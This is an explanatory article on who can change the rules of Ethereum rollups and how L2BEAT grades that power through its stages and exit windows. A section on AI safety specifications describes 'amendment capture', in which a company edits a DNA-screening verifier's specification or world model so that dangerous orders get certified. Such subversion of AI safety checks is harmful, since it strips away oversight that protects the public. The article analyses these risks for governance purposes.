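# Grading how much unilateral upgrade power remains in automated systems

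## What does it mean to hold upgrade power over an automated system?

Upgrade power is the ability to change the rules an automated system enforces. It is unilateral when one organisation or small group can use it without anyone else's consent. An automated system applies its rules without a person deciding each case, but in many systems somebody can still rewrite those rules. People who rely on such a system because its rules look fixed are also relying on whoever holds this power, often without knowing who that is.

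The best-documented examples are rollups, which are blockchains built on top of another blockchain, Ethereum. The research group L2BEAT publishes a grade for each rollup, based largely on who can change its code and how much notice users get of changes. A similar question arises when people check an AI system against written safety rules, because someone has to be able to edit those rules.

### Smart contracts and replaceable code

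Ethereum is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. It can record payments and run programs called smart contracts. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which always dispenses the snack when given the right money and selection. A smart contract can hold assets, and nobody can edit the code at its address after deployment.

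*Upgradeability Is a Bug* (ConsenSys Diligence, 2019) shows why this matters with a toy investment. A smart contract holds one ether, the currency of Ethereum. An investor may add one ether and withdraw two a day later. The same promise from a stranger would be worthless, but the contract is a good deal because the investor can read its code beforehand and know that exactly this code will run.

This permanence also applies to mistakes, so developers looked for ways to replace code after deployment. The most common is the proxy pattern. Users interact with a proxy contract, which has a fixed address and stores the balances. A second contract, the implementation, contains nearly all the rules, and the proxy stores its address. When a user calls the proxy, it runs the implementation's code on the proxy's own stored data. Whoever holds the owner's key can send a transaction that replaces the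 stored address. Users still see the same proxy address and balances, but the new contract's rules now apply.

*Upgrading smart contracts*, another guide on Ethereum's website, distinguishes this from true mutability, since every deployed program stays unchanged. That is correct, but it doesn't protect the investor in ConsenSys Diligence's example. The owner points the proxy at a new implementation named ExitScam, which has one function that only the owner can call, and takes the money. The investor's ether is locked for 24 hours, which gives the owner plenty of time. Even if withdrawals were immediate, the owner could try to get the upgrade processed just before the investor's transaction.

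### How a rollup works

Ethereum can process only a few dozen transactions per second, and its fees rise when it is busy. Rollups exist to relieve that limit. As Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, describe them, they process transactions elsewhere and use contracts on Ethereum to hold the assets and check the results. The cycle runs as follows:

1. A user deposits assets in a bridge contract on Ethereum. The contract locks them, and the rollup credits the user with an equivalent amount.
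2. An operator, usually the company that built the rollup, collects transactions, puts them in order and executes them.
3. The operator posts compressed data about the transactions to Ethereum, together with a state root, a short cryptographic fingerprint of every balance on the rollup.
4. A proof system determines whether Ethereum's contracts accept that state root.
5. A user who wants to leave gives up the assets on the rollup, then shows the bridge contract that this exit is part of an accepted result. The bridge contract releases the original assets.

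Proof systems come in two types. With validity proofs, the operator must attach a cryptographic proof that the new balances follow from the old ones and the listed transactions, and a verifier contract on Ethereum rejects any result without one. Optimistic rollups instead accept a result unless an observer successfully challenges it within a set period, typically about a week. *Optimistic Rollups*, also on Ethereum's website, describes a multi-round version in which the two sides of a dispute repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they disagree about a single step. A contract on Ethereum then evaluates that step, and an operator who posted a false result loses a deposit. One honest challenger is enough to stop a theft. Because of the challenge period, ordinary withdrawals take about seven days.

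An operator could also do harm by ignoring a user's transactions. Rollups deal with this through forced transactions, which users submit through Ethereum and the operator cannot refuse indefinitely. If these and the proof system work, a dishonest operator can delay and obstruct users but cannot take their deposits.

### What a malicious upgrade can do

All of this protection consists of contracts, which sit behind proxies on most rollups. *Beyond L2s Maturity*, by the cryptography auditing firm zkSecurity, describes how someone who controls the upgrade keys of a rollup with validity proofs can steal its deposits. They replace the verifier contract with one that accepts any proof, post a state root that assigns every deposit to them, attach a meaningless proof and withdraw the funds. They don't need to break the cryptography, because the rollup no longer uses it. Forced transactions don't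 help either, because the attacker can finish before anyone reacts or replace the code that handles those transactions.

A malicious upgrade can happen even when the holder of the keys is honest. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), a study of attacks on upgradeable contracts in general, traces most malicious upgrades to stolen private keys. At the blockchain gaming project Wilder World, attackers who compromised a single governance contract could push malicious code into eight others. Users have little information for judging the risk because the people who deployed a contract often control its upgrades alone. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) lists this problem among the main risks of upgradeable contracts.

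### Committees, delays and the chance to leave

Developers can give up upgrade power altogether, as ConsenSys Diligence recommends in most cases, or limit it if they still want to be able to repair their code.

A multi-signature contract, or multisig, divides upgrade power among several members and carries out an action only when enough of them sign. With a k-of-n threshold, at least k of the n members must sign. A 4-of-7 multisig still works if three members lose their keys, and a thief would need four keys to control it. On a rollup, the committee that holds such keys and can change or override the contracts is called a security council. The protection it offers depends on its members being independent of one another, because a single company that held all the keys could act alone.

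Developers can also build in an upgrade delay, an enforced wait between when a change is announced and when it takes effect. ConsenSys Diligence suggests 48 hours for its toy investment. Funds there are locked for at most 24 hours, so an investor who dislikes the announced code has at least 24 more hours to withdraw. This exit window is the upgrade delay minus the time withdrawal takes. If the delay is shorter than the withdrawal time, users cannot withdraw before a harmful change takes effect, even though they were warned.

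A timer alone does not guarantee that users can leave before an upgrade takes effect. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024), a collaboration between zkSecurity and the rollup developer Matter Labs, used a tool called Alloy to search a simplified model of a rollup for sequences of events that break its guarantees. In one such sequence, a user objects to an announced upgrade and submits a forced transaction to leave, but the timer runs out while the transaction is still in the queue, so the new code takes effect before the user has left. The paper proposes locking the queue and emptying it before the upgrade can take effect.

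Any delay long enough to protect users from theft by a corrupt majority also keeps an honest majority from making urgent repairs. In a 2022 discussion of how long rollups should make people wait, one participant asked what would happen if someone found a flaw that could drain the funds within days. The reply was, "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take."

### Operation, pausing and bugs

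Upgrade power is separate from the power to run a system day to day. A rollup's operator chooses the order of transactions and can profit from that choice, and if it goes offline the rollup may stop. But Ishmaev and colleagues point out that even a company that both operates the rollup and produces its validity proofs cannot alter balances at will, as long as nobody can bypass the checks on Ethereum. Upgrade power provides a way to bypass those checks. Often a company operates the rollup while a foundation or an association of token holders controls the upgrade keys through a multisig. Adding more operators would make such a rollup more reliable but would not change who controls its upgrades.

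The power to pause a system is also separate from the power to upgrade it, although the same people may hold both. A security audit of the rollup zkSync by OpenZeppelin (2022) found that a single address, the governor, could freeze the main contract and could also carry out upgrades after a delay. A freeze stops the existing rules from operating without replacing them, so by itself it can trap assets but cannot transfer them to someone else. The two powers are more dangerous together, because if the same party can freeze withdrawals during an upgrade delay, it can prevent users from leaving before the upgrade takes effect.

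Bugs are the third source of confusion. A bug is an error in the current rules, and anyone who finds it can exploit it without holding a key. Upgrade power is a permission that the designers included on purpose. L2BEAT's grades measure how far users must trust particular people. *The Stages Framework*, which explains the grades, warns that a team could easily deploy a very unsafe rollup that still earns the highest one, for instance by using an experimental proof system. Reducing one risk can also increase the other, since upgrade power is the usual tool for fixing bugs, and a team that gives it up early may be unable to correct a fatal mistake.

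### Where the stages came from

The grades began with a November 2022 forum post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, he observed that almost every rollup had launched with a multisig that could force a particular result in case the code was faulty. He called these training wheels and thought them reasonable for young technology. But he complained that users could not easily tell how much a rollup depended on them, and that teams had an incentive to talk about the trustless future rather than the present. He proposed three stages, from full training wheels at Stage 0 to none at Stage 2, partly to inform users and partly to push teams to do work that is less visible than a better interface.

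A member of L2BEAT replied with a quick sorting of existing projects. Optimism, which had no running proof system, went into Stage 0, Arbitrum into Stage 1 and a small rollup called Fuel v1 into Stage 2. L2BEAT then tried letter grades in its *Rollup maturity ranking proposal*, because the group feared that three stages would make most projects look equally unfinished. The grades ran from A to C, with pluses and minuses that made fifteen possible results.

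One objection to the draft was that users would take a higher grade to mean a more secure rollup. L2BEAT answered that it was grading maturity rather than security, but conceded that it probably could not prevent the confusion entirely. A critic then compared a rollup with a proof system whose owners can replace the code instantly to one with no proof system but with a security council and an upgrade delay. The critic argued that the second is probably safer but the first would get the better grade, which is a problem for any single scale. L2BEAT's framework, released in June 2023, went back to Buterin's numbered stages. At Stage 0 a few entities control the rollup, and at Stage 2 code does. L2BEAT has revised the exact requirements several times since.

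### Safety specifications for AI

Some AI researchers want to build systems that resemble a rollup in having an automatic check between the system and the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the dangerous case. They propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

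One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

The people who maintain such a system will need to revise the specification as biology advances. To do this, they need an amendment channel, which is the procedure, people and technical access used to change an agreed set of rules. On a rollup, the channel consists of the proxy, the keys and any delay. For the DNA screener, it might consist of an expert committee that approves the wording and the engineers who can replace the file that the verifier reads.

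Amendment capture occurs when one party gains enough control of the amendment channel to change the rules for its own benefit. Suppose a synthesis company hosts the specification file and is losing money on rejected orders. It raises the permitted risk from one in a million to one in a thousand. The verifier works as well as before, but it now issues valid certificates for sequences it would have rejected the previous day. The company could get the same result through the official process by filling the committee with its own consultants and winning the vote. It could also leave the specification alone and edit the world model so that a dangerous sequence appears harmless.

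In their definition of a guaranteed safe system, Dalrymple and colleagues write that society's risk criteria should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read and contest them. But the definition has no criterion for who may change a specification after that deliberation, so a system could fully meet it even if only one company could make changes.

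## What must a rollup show to reach each stage?

L2BEAT grades a rollup against a written list of requirements. Each stage includes the requirements of the stages below it, so a rollup that fails one Stage 1 requirement stays at Stage 0 even if it meets some Stage 2 requirements. The table combines the official specification, which L2BEAT maintains on its forum, with changes it announced there in 2026.

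| Subject | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollup basics | Calls itself a rollup, posts state roots and all necessary data to Ethereum, has public software that can rebuild the balances | Same | Same |
| Proof system | Works; if optimistic, at least 5 outsiders can challenge | Any restricted list of challengers must include the council members | Anyone can challenge |
| Challenge period, if optimistic | No minimum | 5 days | 7 days |
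| Blocking or faking withdrawals | No limit on what upgrades can do | Bugs aside, possible only by compromising at least 75% of the council | Same |
| Time to exit before an upgrade | No minimum | 7 days, except for council upgrades | 30 days, except for fixes to bugs detected on chain |
| Security council | No requirement | At least 8 participants, at least 75% must sign | May intervene only over bugs detected on chain |
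| Code behind the proofs | No requirement | Provers published, verifiers reproducible (announced February 2026, no start date) | Same |

### Stage 0: being a rollup at all

The Stage 0 requirements ensure that both Ethereum's contracts and outsiders can check the project's results. The bridge contract needs state roots on Ethereum to check withdrawals against, and people outside the company need the underlying data to work out the balances and notice a false one. Some rollups post only the changes in balances rather than the transactions, and their proof system must also confirm that the posted list of changes is complete.

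The software that turns the data back into balances must be public, because the data are of little use without it. L2BEAT marks each requirement separately in its project data, and beside this one it notes that it "has not verified the validity of the node source code".

A project must also call itself a rollup. L2BEAT reworded this requirement in August 2025 to separate self-declared rollups from chains whose teams signal that they might stop following Ethereum's consensus. If Ethereum split into two versions, users of such a chain could not count on it to stay with the version that holds their deposits.

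Stage 0 used to be easier to reach. Optimism was at Stage 0 in 2022 without a running proof system. L2BEAT's *The Recategorization*, in effect since 19 June 2025, moved such projects from the rollup list to a new category called "Other". The proof system must now be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false result, but it may fail to prove some true ones. L2BEAT also moved the requirement for five outside challengers from Stage 1 to Stage 0. Metal, a small chain for banking, is in "Other" because, according to L2BEAT's *Metal* page, its proof system isn't fully functional, so users rely on a single entity to report their balances correctly.

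A Stage 0 rollup therefore has a real check on its operator, but it may have none on whoever holds the upgrade keys.

### The Stage 1 principle

Since 31 July 2025, Stage 1 has been based on the principle that, apart from bugs, compromising at least 75% of the security council must be the only way to block a withdrawal indefinitely or push through an invalid one. The principle applies to every message from the rollup to Ethereum, of which withdrawals are the most important.

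L2BEAT adopted it because the earlier wording had allowed designs that relied on the council to intervene. OP Mainnet, the Optimism project's rollup, had an emergency fallback for bugs in its proof system. A multisig run by the OP Foundation could switch off public challenges, after which only the foundation could propose or dispute results. The foundation used this fallback in August 2024. L2BEAT had accepted the design at Stage 1 because ten of the 13 council members could reverse a false result during the seven-day challenge period.

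L2BEAT's *Stages update*, announced in January 2025, describes how the foundation could still have stolen all the deposits. The foundation would activate the fallback, bribe four council members to do nothing, post a state root that assigned the deposits to itself, and wait seven days. The nine remaining members could not reach the required ten signatures. Raising the threshold would make the theft easier, because with a 13-of-13 council the foundation would need to bribe only one member.

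Protection against censorship had the same weakness. On ZKsync Era, an administrator could install a filter that rejected transactions by sender, destination or amount, and only a large majority of the council or a vote of token holders could remove it. Starknet's operator could choose which transactions submitted through Ethereum to process. Its developers planned to have the council force through the transactions the operator skipped, but at a 75% threshold a few members could have prevented that by refusing to sign.

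Under the principle, a rollup has to remain safe when such a blocking minority does nothing. Several rules follow from this. A list of approved challengers must include the council members, because otherwise an attacker could corrupt the listed challengers and bribe a few council members not to intervene. A small group outside the council may pause the system in an emergency, but the pause must expire and the group must then wait before it can pause again. The council may upgrade the contracts instantly. Companies and token holders may also upgrade them without the council's consent if users have at least seven days to exit first.

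#### What L2BEAT assumes about proposers

No withdrawal can complete unless someone, whom L2BEAT calls a proposer, keeps submitting new state roots to Ethereum. If anyone with the money for a required deposit, or the hardware to produce proofs, may become a proposer, L2BEAT assumes that at least one is working at any time. It acknowledges that these costs may be high enough to leave few proposers in practice.

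When anyone can propose, L2BEAT assumes that at least one proposer will be working, but not that the proposer will treat users fairly. The proposer might process everyone's transactions except those of one person who wants to leave. A Stage 1 rollup therefore needs either forced transactions that every proposer must include or a way for a small part of the council to get blocked transactions processed. When only approved companies can propose, L2BEAT does not assume that one will be working, so the rollup needs another way to continue if they all go offline.

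Several projects have chosen to rely on a small part of the council. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes three of them:

- On Starknet, any three of the 12 council members can take over from the normal operator. Withdrawals stop for good only if ten members refuse to help.
- On Kinto, which has since lost Stage 1, any one of the eight members could dispute a false result.
- On Scroll, a small multisig can pause the chain indefinitely, so the developers gave a minority of the council the power to restart it.

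These arrangements formally satisfy the principle, but Starknet's may not work well in an emergency. Its council members would have to run demanding proving software at short notice, and nobody has specified how a censored user would contact them. The normal operator could also submit its own update before theirs. L2BEAT has since proposed that Stage 1 rollups must be able to function without an active council.

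#### Who counts as a council member

To keep one company from controlling the council, L2BEAT requires at least eight participants who are sufficiently diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and who disclose their names or pseudonyms. It counts several addresses belonging to one entity as one participant.

If a council has eight keys and needs six signatures, but one company holds three of the keys, L2BEAT would count six participants. The company and any three others could reach six signatures, so four of the six participants, or 67%, would control the council. The council would fail both the size and threshold requirements.

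### Stage 2: limiting the council

At Stage 1, users still have to trust the council not to act against them. Stage 2 removes most of the council's discretion and makes the other requirements correspondingly stricter.

Anyone must be able to challenge a false result on an optimistic rollup, so that users do not depend on a list of approved challengers. Users must also have at least 30 days to exit before an unwanted upgrade takes effect, even if the rollup's token holders voted for it, since users who lost the vote may still want to leave. A later section explains how to calculate the actual exit time.

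The council may act quickly only when a contract on Ethereum can confirm that something has gone wrong. L2BEAT's example is Polygon zkEVM, a rollup with validity proofs. Its contracts enter an emergency mode if someone submits proofs of two different results for the same batches of transactions and the verifier accepts both. The same starting balances and transactions can lead to only one correct result, so at least one of the two must be false and the verifier must have a bug. A contract can establish this by comparing the results, without asking the council. The council may then upgrade the code immediately.

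The test is narrow because it requires someone to submit a contradiction to the contract. A council member who learns of a serious flaw from a private email has no contradiction to submit, and would have to announce the repair and wait 30 days. The test also misses a theft that uses a single false proof, unless someone submits the correct proof in time.

A rollup can also meet these limits if no one can upgrade it. Facet Bluebird's core contracts, including its proof system, are all immutable, and L2BEAT placed it at Stage 2. Its developers had also deployed two contracts for holding users' tokens, one of which depended on a single key. L2BEAT treated that one as external, so it did not affect the grade. L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal* of October 2025 would make this a general rule by grading the system that carries messages and assessing most token contracts separately. Commenters supported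 the idea, but the specification's changelog had no entry for it as of April 2026.

### What changed in 2026

The changelog does not reliably list the most recent revisions. On 10 April 2026, its latest entry was still the August 2025 rewording of what counts as a rollup. In July 2026, the extended explainer on L2BEAT's website was still dated 23 July 2025 and contained none of the 2026 changes. Finding the current standard therefore also requires reading the forum announcements.

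#### A shorter challenge period

L2BEAT announced only one change to the stages as already in effect in 2026, a shorter minimum challenge period for optimistic rollups. Its *Stage 1 update* of 30 April reduced the period from seven days to five at Stage 1 and left it at seven for Stage 2.

The seven days come from a worst case in which most of Ethereum's validators, the participants who add new blocks, collude to keep challenges out. They could then steal money from an idle account on an optimistic rollup by blocking challenges until a false result became final. They could not do this on Ethereum itself, where moving the money requires the owner's signature. Ethereum's users would have to detect the attack and switch to a version of the network that excludes the colluding validators. L2BEAT estimates this would take about six days, which leaves one day for the challenge. L2BEAT's *Optimistic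 rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* addresses the debate about where the seven-day figure came from, which began when L2BEAT started enforcing it strictly.

L2BEAT decided that requiring rollups to withstand this worst case was too demanding for Stage 1. A Stage 1 council can already replace the code instantly, and L2BEAT considers a corrupt council more likely than a corrupt majority of validators. L2BEAT allowed one day for bribery and four days for network disruption.

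The one-day figure comes from calculating the fee a defender must offer to get a challenge included. To keep the challenge out, an attacker must outbid that fee in every block, so the fee that defeats the attacker is roughly the attacker's budget divided by the number of blocks in the period. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day, so a defender would need to offer about $14 million to beat an attacker with $100 billion. In a December 2025 discussion, L2BEAT showed how much this fee depends on the length of the period. Against an attacker with $10 billion, the defender needs about $33 million for a one-hour period, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week.

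The four days for network disruption are more of a judgement. L2BEAT had found no systematic research on how long such disruption could last. Buterin had suggested an upper bound of 12 hours, based on the worst attacks and failures in Ethereum's history, and L2BEAT multiplied that by eight. One participant in the December discussion warned that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by flooding a challenger's connection and then bribing validators to ignore whatever got through. Adding the two allowances leaves a full day for the bidding contest after four days of disruption.

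The cut also resolved the case of Arbitrum One, which had a challenge period of only six days and eight hours because its developers had assumed that Ethereum produced a block every 13 seconds. L2BEAT left it at Stage 1 while the cut was under discussion, even though its challenge period was below the published minimum.

#### Code that users can check

In February, L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* announced four conditions that "will become" part of Stage 1. It gave no start date, and the changelog did not include them two months later. L2BEAT has clearly decided to adopt the conditions, but they may not be in force yet.

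Two of the conditions concern provers and verifiers. A prover is the software that produces a validity proof for the verifier contract to check. L2BEAT's November 2025 draft, *New Stage 1 requirements for ZK setups*, gives a separate reason for publishing each. Users need the prover so they can produce proofs themselves if the operator goes offline. They need the verifier's source code to see which rules it enforces. Because a company could publish one program and deploy another, the project must also provide instructions that let anyone compile the source and obtain exactly what is on Ethereum.

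Another condition applies the same requirement to the programs whose execution the proofs cover, including those that settle disputes on optimistic rollups. The remaining condition concerns trusted setups, which generate a proof system's parameters from secret random values. Someone who kept those values could forge proofs. A Stage 1 rollup may not use a setup that L2BEAT rates red, its worst rating. Zircuit and Loopring were among three projects that failed this condition in February.

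Lighter, a rollup for trading, failed because it had not published the source code of one of its verifiers. It had published the code by May, and L2BEAT confirmed that the code reproduced the deployed verifier byte for byte, according to a post collected in Backlist's *@l2beat* (2026).

#### Proposals without a decision

Some chains work like rollups but store their transaction data somewhere other than Ethereum to save money. If the operator withholds the data, observers cannot construct a challenge and users may be unable to show what they own. In March 2026, L2BEAT proposed a separate set of stages for these chains. Stage 0 would require a committee or another network to attest that the data are available. Stage 1 would require a contract on Ethereum to check that attestation before accepting a result. Stage 2 would require those who store the data to put up assets they would lose if they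 misbehave.

L2BEAT warned that a Stage 1 chain of this kind would not be equivalent to a Stage 1 rollup, because users would also have to trust whoever stores the data. The operator and the data committee could steal funds together without compromising the security council. L2BEAT posted the proposal for feedback. The forum's index, L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework*, shows that the post had received no replies by 30 October and lists no later thread adopting the proposal.

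The index lists one more thread that may be a revision, *Ossification (announcement and call for feedback)*, which has six replies and was last active on 7 October 2026. In software, ossification usually means that a system's rules become fixed. The title does not show that L2BEAT has changed any stage requirement, and the index lists no later thread that shows such a change.

### Grading an invented rollup

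Larkspur is an invented optimistic rollup run by a company of the same name. Its developers have done most of the work for Stage 1 and some for Stage 2. The table applies the current requirements, including those announced in February 2026.

| Requirement | What Larkspur has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 0** | | |
| Calls itself a rollup | Yes, on its website | Pass |
| State roots on Ethereum | Posted every hour | Pass |
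| Data on Ethereum | All transactions, compressed | Pass |
| Software to rebuild balances | Source code is public | Pass |
| Working proof system | Yes | Pass |
| At least 5 outside challengers | Anyone may challenge | Pass |
| **Stage 1** | | |
| Challenge period of at least 5 days | 6 days | Pass |
| Properly formed council | 12 unrelated, publicly named members; 9 must sign | Pass |
| At least 7 days to exit before upgrades from outside the council | Company upgrades leave 10 days | Pass |
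| Protection from censorship | Anyone may propose; forced transactions take at most a day | Pass |
| Reproducible dispute program | Source and instructions are public | Pass |
| No indefinite blocking without 75% of the council | Company can pause withdrawals with no time limit; only 9 council members can lift the pause | **Fail** |
| **Stage 2** | | |
| Anyone may challenge | Yes | Pass |
| Challenge period of at least 7 days | 6 days | Fail |
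| At least 30 days to exit before upgrades | 10 days for company upgrades, none for council upgrades | Fail |
| Council limited to bugs detected on chain | Council can upgrade at any time | Fail |

The pause alone keeps Larkspur at Stage 0. If the company pauses withdrawals and four council members refuse to lift the pause, the other eight cannot reach nine signatures. The company and a third of the council can therefore block users' funds indefinitely. The Stage 1 principle covers indefinite blocking as well as theft, so the pause violates it even though the company cannot take the money this way.

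The developers could fix this as Scroll did, by letting any three council members lift the pause. Withdrawals would then stop permanently only if ten of the 12 members refused to lift it. The developers could also make the pause expire after three days and prevent the company from pausing again for several weeks. L2BEAT subtracts such a pause from the notice that users get of company upgrades, so Larkspur's ten days would shrink to seven, the minimum for Stage 1.

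## How much time do users have to leave before a change takes effect?

Besides pauses such as Larkspur's, L2BEAT subtracts the time that users need to get out:

exit window = upgrade delay − time needed to exit

L2BEAT adopted this formula in December 2023, when it replaced its "Upgradeability" rating with one called "Exit Window". L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, which defines five colour-coded risk ratings, rates a window red if it is under seven days, yellow if it is at least seven but less than 30 days, and green if it is 30 days or more. A rollup with a red window can still qualify for Stage 1, because Stage 1 exempts upgrades by the security council.

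### Leaving without the operator

To withdraw, a user normally needs the operator to include their transaction and post a state root that reflects it. If the operator can refuse to do either, even a 30-day upgrade delay is useless, because the operator can block the withdrawal until the delay ends.

L2BEAT allows a window above zero only if users can leave without the operator's cooperation. They must be able to force a transaction or produce blocks themselves, and they must also be able to post state roots or, on a rollup built for a single application, freeze the system and withdraw against the last accepted root. One L2BEAT entry lists the window for standard upgrades as "None" because the central operator can censor withdrawals.

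*Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits, 2024) describes an instant upgrade on the rollup Blast. After a theft from an application there, the operators upgraded the contract to reject forced transactions from three addresses. They were trying to stop the thief, but they could have trapped any other user in the same way.

### Ten days on one rollup, minus seven on another

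L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* reports that users of that rollup have ten days to exit before a regular upgrade takes effect. The upgrade waits eight days in a timelock on the rollup and three days in another on Ethereum. Forcing a transaction can take one day, which leaves 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 days.

The upgrade takes 17 days and 8 hours in total, including Arbitrum's challenge period of 6 days and 8 hours between the two timelocks. A user's withdrawal has to pass through a challenge period of the same length, so that part of the delay gives users no extra time to leave.

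The time users have to leave can change even if the timelocks don't. In February 2025, L2BEAT credited Arbitrum One with an exit window of only seven days, although its timelocks were already eight and three days long. Outsiders could then post a state root only after the approved proposers had been inactive for 12 days and 17 hours, so a user who acted after the seventh day might have been unable to finish withdrawing before the upgrade. Now that anyone can post a root at any time, the three-day timelock on Ethereum also counts toward the window.

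Another L2BEAT entry describes a chain that stores its data on a separate network, EigenDA. Its security council can upgrade the contracts without notice, and a withdrawal takes seven days. The window is 0 − 7 = −7 days, which L2BEAT displays as "None" but stores as −604,800 seconds. To leave before an upgrade, a user would have to start withdrawing a week before the council acted. Even that might fail, because only approved proposers can post state roots, and withdrawals freeze if those proposers stop posting.

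### Regular and emergency upgrades

L2BEAT lists a second exit window for Arbitrum One as "None (emergency upgrade path)". Regular upgrades begin with a token holder vote or a security council proposal and go through all the delays. In an emergency, nine of the council's 12 members can skip the delays. Both paths end at the same contract, through which the council or the token holders can change everything else.

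L2BEAT uses the regular upgrade path to decide between red and yellow, and adds a warning symbol if a council can upgrade instantly. For green, it allows only the emergency upgrades permitted in Stage 2.

There is a good case for grading the fastest path instead, because an attacker who controlled nine of the council's keys would have no reason to choose the slow one. The ten-day delay protects Arbitrum's users from a hostile majority of token holders, but not from the council.

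However, a grade based on the fastest path would hardly distinguish one project from another. Ishmaev and colleagues found instant upgrades without an exit window in about 86% of 129 projects. Such a grade would also give developers no credit for slowing down upgrades by companies and token holders. A delay is useful even to people who stay, because it gives the council time to cancel a malicious proposal. L2BEAT publishes both windows, which is more informative than either number alone if readers look beyond the colour.

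Councils use the emergency path for repairs. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a change to one setting that prevented computers running the chain from reaching different results. In August 2025, a bug on Scroll stopped the prover from proving some valid results, which delayed withdrawals. Scroll's council installed a fix the same day, according to Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025). A mandatory 30-day delay, meant to give users time to leave, would have held up the fix and kept them waiting to withdraw. But Arbitrum's council is not limited to repairs, and a later section describes a freeze it carried out.

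### What the formal model checks

Chaliasos and colleagues used a formal model, described by zkSecurity, to show that a timer alone cannot stop an upgrade from taking effect before a user waiting in the queue can leave. They assume that the operator and the administrators may all be malicious, but that Ethereum and the cryptography work.

Under the rules for forced transactions, the rollup cannot finalise a new state without processing the transaction at the front of the queue. The other queued transactions keep their order, and each leaves the queue only when the rollup finalises it. An operator who wants to ignore one user therefore has to stop the whole rollup.

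After an upgrade's notice period, the queue closes, and the new code takes effect only once the queue is empty.

The model also covers blacklists, which some operators may want for legal reasons. A new blacklist joins the queue like a transaction, so it cannot stop anything ahead of it. The contract has to refuse banned transactions that arrive after the blacklist. Otherwise one could reach the front of the queue and halt the rollup, which could neither process nor skip it.

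Alloy checks these rules only up to a chosen size. One check covers ten objects of each type and 20 steps, so it would miss a problem that first appears at step 21. Alloy also cannot represent arbitrary new code, so the model represents an upgrade as a change to the blacklist. The model shows that users who join the queue in time go before the upgrade, but not how many days they need to join it. It also omits attacks that flood the system. If the operator stops the rollup instead of processing the queue, the upgrade never takes effect, but users can't leave unless they can post results themselves.

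### Can everyone leave at once?

All withdrawals go through Ethereum, where block space is limited. In early 2025, Buterin calculated that 7.56 million users could leave in a week, as Ilyas reports in *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Pushes for Higher L1 Gas Limits*. This figure corresponds to one withdrawal per user at 120,000 gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. A block could hold 36 million gas at the time, but Ethereum adjusts its fees to keep average use at about half the limit. That leaves room for 150 withdrawals per block, and there are 50,400 blocks in a week.

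Users often hold more than one asset, and each needs its own withdrawal. Tom Lehman, in *Beyond Stage 2*, considers three million users with ten assets each. He estimates that each withdrawal would cost $30 at the high fees likely in a mass exit, or $900 million in total. At the same block limit, these 30 million withdrawals would take up about 93% of Ethereum's average capacity for 30 days, so they would fit into a Stage 2 window only if almost nobody else used Ethereum that month. A seven-day window would have room for a quarter of them.

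Larger blocks would help users leave. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Argues for 10x Gas Limit Hike on Ethereum*, Buterin thought Ethereum might need up to nine times its capacity to handle the collapse of a large rollup.

The attacker pays only a small transaction fee to start the upgrade. Lehman points out that whoever controls upgrades could therefore extort users by demanding slightly less than the cost of leaving, and most users would do better to pay. A user with $20 of some token would lose money by withdrawing it. Lehman co-founded Facet, which competes with rollups that rely on exit windows, but his argument depends on Ethereum's fees rather than on the merits of his own design. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation task force on privacy for institutions, adds that users without ether on Ethereum itself cannot take part in a mass exit because they cannot pay the fees.

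### Assets inside applications

Many users also deposit their assets in applications such as lending pools, so the rollup's records show the application's contract as the holder. While the rollup is running, a user can force one transaction to take the assets out of the application and another to withdraw them to Ethereum. But the application may have its own waiting period. In Lehman's example, a contract that releases tokens once a week could reduce a 30-day window to about 23 days. If it released them once a quarter, the whole window could pass without a release.

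Tokens created on the rollup itself are harder to recover. The bridge contract on Ethereum never held them, so it can't release them. Someone could create replacements on Ethereum, but exchanges and lenders would have to agree on which replacement to accept.

If the rollup has stopped, users cannot operate the application either. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (Figueira, Derka and colleagues, 2025) proposes "resolver" contracts, which use the last accepted state root to determine which user owns which of the assets an application holds. Users can then withdraw their assets on Ethereum. IPTF observes that most applications have no resolver and calls balances in those applications "effectively unescapable".

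L2BEAT's formula doesn't account for these obstacles. It gives the time available to users who can move their assets freely and whose transactions fit in Ethereum's available capacity.

### Aztec's unchangeable exit

On Aztec, a rollup for private transactions, changes approved by token holders took effect after 30 days. Withdrawing could take up to 20 of those days, so in March 2026 L2BEAT calculated that users had a window of only 10 days to leave. The 20-day figure came from a simulation because how soon Aztec's many independent operators would include a user's transaction depended partly on chance.

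Aztec's public voting procedure also made repairs risky. In March, Aztec disclosed a critical flaw in version 4 of its software but withheld the details. The vote on the repaired version would reveal those details, so Aztec told users to withdraw before 25 June, The Defiant reported.

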